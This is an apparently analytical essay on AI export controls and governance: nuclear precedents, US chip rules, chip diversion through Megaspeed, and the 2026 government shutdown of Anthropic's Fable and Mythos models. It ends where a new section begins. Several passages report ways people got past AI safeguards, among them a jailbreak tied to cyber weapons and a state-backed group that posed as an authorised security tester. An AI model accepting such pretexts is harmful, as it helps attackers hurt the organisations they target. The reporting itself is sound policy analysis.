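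AI has both of the problems that make a technology hard to inspect, which puts it in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and that access could expose much else. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse such access, and suggest limiting what countries do with AI instead of what they possess. Klyman and Piliero favour the same approach, and cite a Cold War agreement that restrained how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other without limiting the ships themselves. The drawback of limiting behaviour is that nobody can respond to a violation until the harm is done.

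This verdict on AI is a prediction that the study's data did not test. The data covered weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors, or technologies that only improve other weapons. Much of military AI belongs in these excluded groups. The prediction also assumed that inspectors would examine algorithms. An agreement that counted chips or measured electricity would reveal less, but it would also prove less about what the chips were doing. Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart, and the same might happen with AI, for instance if governments kept military work out of the data centres they opened to inspection.

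### The dispute over the analogy

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would waste time and energy. They argue that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They prefer standards bodies and regulators like those for aviation, telecommunications and medicines.

Klyman and Piliero reach a similar conclusion partly because they see "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear technology that AI lacks. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes this kind of claim in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She writes that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the line was, and that governments settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. India's "peaceful" explosion, South Korea's "training laboratory" and the long argument over Iranian enrichment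 all support her view.

The lack of an obvious place to set limits is no reason to give up on AI agreements. But nuclear negotiators could at least define their limits in kilograms and percentages, whose significance didn't change over time. The nearest equivalent for AI is an amount of computing power, which negotiators would have to revise constantly.

Sophia Hatz offers a different defence in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, which one proposal adapts by having rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to race to superintelligence. It also provides warnings, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rivals close behind,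 with little time for safety work. Finally, it makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since American officials once seriously proposed international ownership of the nuclear industry.

Hatz's selection probably favours this conclusion, because the review left out works that discuss the analogy without drawing on a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Still, some critics use the analogy as Hatz describes. Gibbons, for example, finds it helpful on one point, arguing that too much depends on one person in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually help others harm millions of people.

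The nuclear analogy can also give false reassurance. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, observes that those who invoke the nuclear arms race already know that governments managed it. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted four years. In 2024 a congressional commission nonetheless recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and the following year the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

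### Three other precedents

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer argues that nuclear governance is the best guide if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If the risks turn out to be small, governments could instead follow the example of the internet, where the United States paid for early research and left technical standards largely to private bodies.

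The other two precedents involve technologies that are risky but cheap. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until the late 1990s. The controls probably slowed its spread, but the most determined users got it anyway, and American software companies lost sales. Manufacturers also built deliberately weak versions for export, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023.

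Genetic engineers had more success by restraining themselves. In the 1970s they paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, and academic and industrial laboratories all observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. But the researchers were a small group who agreed on the risks. In 2018, when the field was larger and more divided, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, violating his country's regulations. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development had even less effect, and Vermeer notes that many of its signatories ignored it.

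Vermeer presents these as alternative futures for AI, but because costs fall so fast, they could also be successive stages in the spread of a single capability. When a model first appears, matching it requires a very expensive supply of chips and a site visible from space, so nuclear-style controls on equipment can have some effect. A few years later, a small company may be able to afford to match it, and encryption and genetic engineering become closer comparisons. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay this, but they think the harder question is what the country imposing them should do with the extra time.

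## American controls on AI chips, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It wanted to stop Chinese developers from training frontier models that could help China's armed forces. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls' real target is AI, and that they cover chips only because AI needs so many of them. GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors to train in 2023, and a frontier model may need millions by 2030.

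The controls are the largest attempt so far to apply denial to AI. The United States has tightened, relaxed and tightened them again, so they are hard to judge as a single policy.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The AI chip supply chain has other chokepoints besides Nvidia and TSMC. American companies sell most of the software for designing advanced chips and many of the essential machines in chip factories. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories use ASML's older immersion machines, which can print nearly as finely by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. AI chips also need very fast memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. The United States restricted exports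 of that memory in December 2024.

Export laws normally cover goods leaving the country, but Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. The United States controls them through its foreign direct product rule, which claims authority over an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory meets that test. TSMC complies because it could not run its plants for long without American tools.

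The United States has more power over foreign chipmakers than suppliers of nuclear equipment ever had over one another, because a chipmaker that ignores the American rules may lose its own supplies. In 1975, France could block a common rule for nuclear suppliers by refusing it. The United States still needed help with lithography, and persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own controls in 2023.

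### The performance threshold

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits gives roughly the same rating whichever length a company advertises. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also needs one if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop companies from selling small, powerful chips for customers to combine.

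| | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Chip area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Licence needed under the 2023 thresholds | Yes | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after seeing the rule. For chips of the H20's density, a lower tier of controls starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 2,368.

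The H20 is a poor chip for training but a good one for running finished models, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second and the H100 about 3.35. TPP does not measure memory speed, and this omission has become more serious as developers get more of their gains from the computation done when a model is used.

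### Tightening and retreat

The first version of the rule had a larger gap because it covered a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with others at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600, so the company lowered the speed to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It did much the same with the H100 to make the H800. Both Chinese versions were legal for about a year, until Commerce dropped the speed condition in October 2023. The 2023 rule also covered companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated.

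That year matters in judging whether the controls work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and The Cipher Brief presents it as a sign that efficient algorithms can make up for missing chips. But DeepSeek trained the model underneath R1 on 2,048 H800s, which had the full TPP of an H100. R1 is good evidence of DeepSeek's skill but weaker evidence that denial fails, because the United States had not yet denied China that chip.

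The Trump administration reversed the policy in 2025. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme inherited from President Biden. It began requiring licences for the H20 chip in April, agreed to grant them in July, and arranged in August to take 15 per cent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the threshold and nearly seven times that of the H20. The following month, Commerce replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000. The Cipher Brief describes conditional sales as a bet that controlled access will preserve some leverage, and reports critics' reply that American companies might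 be funding the Chinese technology that will replace theirs.

China had also found a chokepoint in rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. In October 2025 it announced much wider licensing requirements for them, and the United States suspended some planned restrictions as part of a truce. Asia Society describes the result as a two-way contest for leverage that could impose lasting costs on commercial and defence supply chains.

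For more than a year after that, Commerce added no companies to its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence for American goods. It held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The United States had waived its sanctions on Pakistan in the 1980s for a similar reason.

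Inconsistency also affects other suppliers. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, Bonnie Jenkins (2026), who served as the State Department's under secretary for arms control, argues that export controls work best when other countries restrict similar goods, and that those countries will want to know whether Washington puts money or security first. A Dutch minister asked to give up ASML's sales to China, for example, could reasonably raise that question.

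### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. By August, American officials were studying how widespread this was, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

The Commerce Department filed a new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), has three main parts.

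It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that the supplier knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies. Commerce will decide applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12 million, counting linked data centres together:

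12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been almost three times the limit. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for running a finished model.

Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and videos. This exemption may be hard to police from outside the data centre.

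Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Department says it may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

The controls also cover chip factories. In 2024 researchers found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently ordered through an intermediary. Factories must now treat an advanced chip as a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and customers based in China and some other countries have fewer ways to show it.

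The rule had some effect almost immediately. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries. Banks paused loans for related projects, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how a buyer could satisfy the old rules on paper. McGuire describes its early history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on reporting by The New York Times.

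In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a holding company owned by the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new Singaporean entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba then agreed to become its main customer. Megaspeed used this agreement to raise billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips, which needed no licence because the buyer was officially Singaporean.

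American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies. McGuire thinks some may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres could buy chips freely because a sale inside the United States is not an export.

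Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board voted ten days later to restore him as president, chief executive and director, and announced this on 23 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026). He was still chief executive in early December. Articles published while he was out of office, such as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), call him the former chief executive.

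Also on 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Applications to supply them now face a presumption of denial. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

More than two years passed between the start of the investigation and the listing. In the 1970s British officials watched Pakistan buy centrifuge parts but had no forum for organising a response. American officials in 2025 had the information and the legal power to act, so the delay looks more like a choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for the delay, and Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

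### The December hearing and the bills

Huang answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, then appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold to server makers, and that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

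Senators of both parties were hostile. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the affair mattered less than why the government had allowed Nvidia's sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

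McGuire thinks the most important unanswered question is how many chips went to Megaspeed and where they are now. Huang would not give a figure. McGuire also sees a danger in leaving enforcement to private companies. A seller may lose the sale by investigating a customer thoroughly, and without that investigation it can truthfully say it did not know.

McGuire thinks Congress will probably pass three bills on the subject by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, so a president could not trade them away as Trump did the H200. The MATCH Act would ban the export of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. If it worked, it would hurt China more than a ban on chips, because Chinese factories depend on the machines, but the Netherlands would also have to give up a large market.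 The third, the Remote Access Security Act, which Nanos and colleagues also expect to pass, would bring renting chips under export law. Existing law is much clearer about goods than about services, so the November rule works around the gap by regulating the chips a data centre receives.

### How many chips got through

Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip takes 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 to one million chips.

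Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as arriving from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records sending to China. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they went next, so a server shipped from Taiwan through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Many of the servers are also ordinary, unrestricted models. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, about the price of an AI server.

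They put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips, roughly a quarter of their total. The rest of that total depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells, and on their belief that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. The trade figures are persuasive evidence of large-scale diversion, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure is much less certain.

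### Chinese chips and Chinese models

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip in mid-2026, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The 950PR's total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000 by Huawei's published specifications, half the H100's.

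China also makes far fewer AI chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. On paper, those would equal roughly 485,000 H100s, or a third of the computing power in the Colossus 2 data centre. The figure is a plan rather than actual output, and it excludes Huawei's other AI chips and those of its Chinese competitors, but the difference in scale is still very large.

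The size of the overall gap depends on what analysts count. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally. Selling China the B30A, a scaled-down version of Blackwell, would cut that ratio to less than four. In the most permissive case, in which other American companies also sold comparable chips, China would obtain slightly more computing power than the United States.

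Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, puts the gap much lower, at about six or seven times. Rhodium, a research firm that specialises in China, compares all the computing installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad. IFP counted only one year's additions and assumed perfect enforcement. Rhodium's number is the better guide to how much computing Chinese developers actually have.

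The gap between the models is smaller still. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, puts the American lead before November at three to six months. He expects it to grow to nine months because the United States and its AI companies are restricting access to smuggled and rented chips and training on American models' answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both forecasts were made when the restrictions were only weeks old.

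A sixfold gap in computing can produce a lag of only a few months because software improves so quickly. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, better software makes up a sixfold shortage in about nine months:

log 6 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.78 years

Doubling the gap would add another 0.3 years, or less than four months. If the yearly gain is only threefold, the lower estimate, doubling the gap would add nearly eight months. These figures assume that Chinese developers get the same software improvements as American ones, and they ignore the extra computing that a leader can use to run experiments and serve customers. As a rough guide, though, even very successful chip controls are likely to add months rather than years to the American lead.

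### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium estimates how the gap would change under two American policies. In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its limits on renting and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. In both scenarios, it must also stop smuggling and cut off access through unregulated data centres, because otherwise Chinese companies would have little reason to accept American terms.

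Under the transactional policy, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power peaks at seven in 2027. Under the strict policy, it doubles from six to twelve that year. By 2030, the ratio depends heavily on Chinese factories.

| American computing as a multiple of China's, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
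| Strict policy | 17 | 5 |

Critics of the controls say that strictness causes the quick growth. Even if a strict policy guaranteed that growth and a transactional one prevented it, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy. On Rhodium's numbers, the strict policy does at least as well as the transactional one in every other case.

But the ratio omits several important differences. With quick growth, China would own its computing and its factories would still be expanding after 2030. Under the transactional policy, much of its computing would be in American companies' data centres, where the United States could switch it off, and American firms would have earned more from Chinese customers. Rhodium expects neither policy in pure form. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will probably lead to a muddle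 in which China keeps building its own industry while the United States never fully commits.

### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Huang told senators that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad where the government allows it. Rhodium describes the wider argument that tighter controls would only hasten China's independence and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing.

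The nuclear cases offer some support for the argument that embargoes can weaken a supplier's leverage. India needed its suppliers less after its embargo, while South Korea stayed dependent on the United States and gave in to its threats. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants the United States to combine narrower restrictions with investment in its own research and industry.

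This is hard to apply to China. Its government set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it wanted independence even without them. It has also discouraged companies from buying the American chips on offer. South Korea accepted its dependence because it needed an ally, and China has no such reason. Selling China more chips might slow Huawei by taking some of its customers, but Beijing can protect Huawei's market whenever it likes.

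The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to use domestic chips and put up with their faults. That gives Huawei revenue and experience it would otherwise have struggled to get, but it can't easily use the money to buy lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the controls could matter for several more years. After that, Kemp's point about centrifuges would apply to lithography too.

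### Can a lead pay for caution?

Both sides' views depend partly on what they expect from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think the United States has a short time to use its lead in computing before AI can build its successors without human help. Huang and others see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of the technology. If they are right, a lead of a few months would bring some sales but little other benefit.

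Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues, according to Rhodium's summary, that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits on frontier development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. On this view, denying China chips makes restraint possible, because a developer nine months ahead could spend six months testing a model and still be ahead.

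The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a lead only creates the opportunity to slow down. American developers also race one another, and weakening Chinese competitors doesn't change that. Slowing them all down would require a law or an agreement. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years and reached no agreement with Moscow on controlling them in that time. Amodei's company also competes with Chinese developers, and Huang's wants to sell to them, so neither man is disinterested.

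In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence as a different way to restrain rival powers. They argue that rivals will deter one another because a state that fears another is close to building overwhelmingly powerful AI can sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They combine deterrence with non-proliferation aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and would protect model weights from theft.

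Amodei argues that a large lead gives a country time, but Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that looks ready to turn its lead into dominance invites an attack. If China's leaders believed the United States was about to reach full AI self-improvement with twelve times their computing power, a promise to use the lead for safety testing would probably not reassure them, because they could not verify it. The United States might have to let them see some of its developers' work, which would add some governance to its policy of denial.

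Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage requires knowing what the rival is training, and the outside of a data centre reveals very little about that. The threat would also do little against a rival that steals a finished model's weights.

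## Controls on AI models and the release of open weights

A finished AI model is a file, so a government that wants to deny it to others has to control information instead of goods. The United States has tried this several times, with nuclear weapon designs and software.

### Secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing fissile material is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The government has argued that the rule covers even a weapon design that a private citizen works out from public sources.

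In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together without access to classified documents. A federal judge blocked the article in March, but in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the secrecy rule was constitutional. The disclosure probably did little to spread the bomb, because readers who understood the design still lacked the plutonium to build one.

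Encryption is a closer precedent for AI, because the software was the finished product. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program in 1991 that soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but never brought charges. The export rules covered software on a disk but not a printed book, so Zimmermann published the source code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan into a computer. Cody (2026) writes in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that by 1996 officials had recognised they could not contain published mathematics. The Clinton administration then moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to milder Commerce Department controls.

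In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group of 41 countries, added tools for "intrusion software" to its control list, partly to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The definition described what the software did, such as avoiding detection and extracting data. Security firms test their clients' defences with software that does the same things. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, withdrew it after the industry protested, and did not put a rule into effect until 2022, with exceptions for defensive work.

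President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, imposed the first export controls on model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not send the weights of the largest models to China or Russia, and could store them in most other countries only under strict security. The rule exempted open-weight models. President Trump scrapped the rule that May.

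### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked most requests connected with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

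The government's stated reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that it could help make a working cyber weapon. He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that the government already knew about.

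Anthropic later tested other models on the same task. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's decision to leave GPT-5.5 on sale is hard to reconcile with its reasoning. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. The government could reasonably worry that one hole in Fable's safeguards meant there were others, because the underlying model was better at hacking than anything else on the market. That worry would have justified urgent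 testing more easily than a worldwide shutdown.

The safeguards cannot easily screen out attackers, who often make the same requests as defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants worried about inspectors having to judge what a plant's operator intended. Screening requests to an AI model requires the same kind of judgement, based on a few lines of text.

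Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more innocent requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, share information about jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

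### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in private and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

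American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This rule might well cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the file of weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether it covers a customer, who sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because export controls had not traditionally covered remote use.

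The department could argue that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review responds that a skilled person can also work backwards from ordinary software to something like its source code, but the rules still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in America as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. This would support controls on particular answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreigner only if the safeguards didn't work.

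A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, with the legal question still unsettled.

By then, foreign customers had seen that one letter could turn off an American product worldwide. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open weights to customers who wanted to control their own fate. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheap open-weight models. India also responded to a cut-off by reducing its dependence on its suppliers, but building its nuclear industry took decades, whereas a company can often switch AI models within days.

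### The voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model had to be to fall under the framework. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) judged that they had almost certainly not finished when the Commerce Department forced a model off the market.

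On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that a president could secretly favour some companies or political allies.

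The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen the government shut down its main competitor's best model. American threats worked on Anthropic for much the same reason they worked on Taiwan. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors would have worried that the government might switch off its models again. The commitments that followed look like governance because they include testing and shared information, but companies can't rely on rules they haven't seen. Just before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive,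 Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

### How far behind are open models?

An order to one company cannot withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

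The best open-weight models are Chinese. According to Aspen Digital, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was only four to seven months behind the frontier. XBOW, a company that automates security testing, said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier. Kimi K3 followed in July, and British and American government testers found its cyber abilities better than GLM-5.2's but well below those of the latest closed models.

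If a lag of four to seven months also applied to the first version of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026.

A lag measured in months can hide a growing difference in ability. The British government estimates that AI's cyber abilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. For a model seven months behind, the frontier's advantage is:

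- doubling every eight months: 2^(7/8) ≈ 1.8 times
- doubling every four months: 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4 times

When progress speeds up, defenders have the same seven months to prepare for a much bigger change.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation is one reason the followers stay close, since it requires a huge number of questions to the leader's model but not access to its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of distillation. Just Security also cites it as part of the reason Chinese companies have matched American models within months.

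This makes it hard to sell a model widely while denying it to rivals. A company can refuse service to customers it suspects, but the questions used to distill a model may look much like any other customer's. Limiting a new model to selected partners should delay copying, though Just Security reports that at least one group gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

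### American companies and Chinese models

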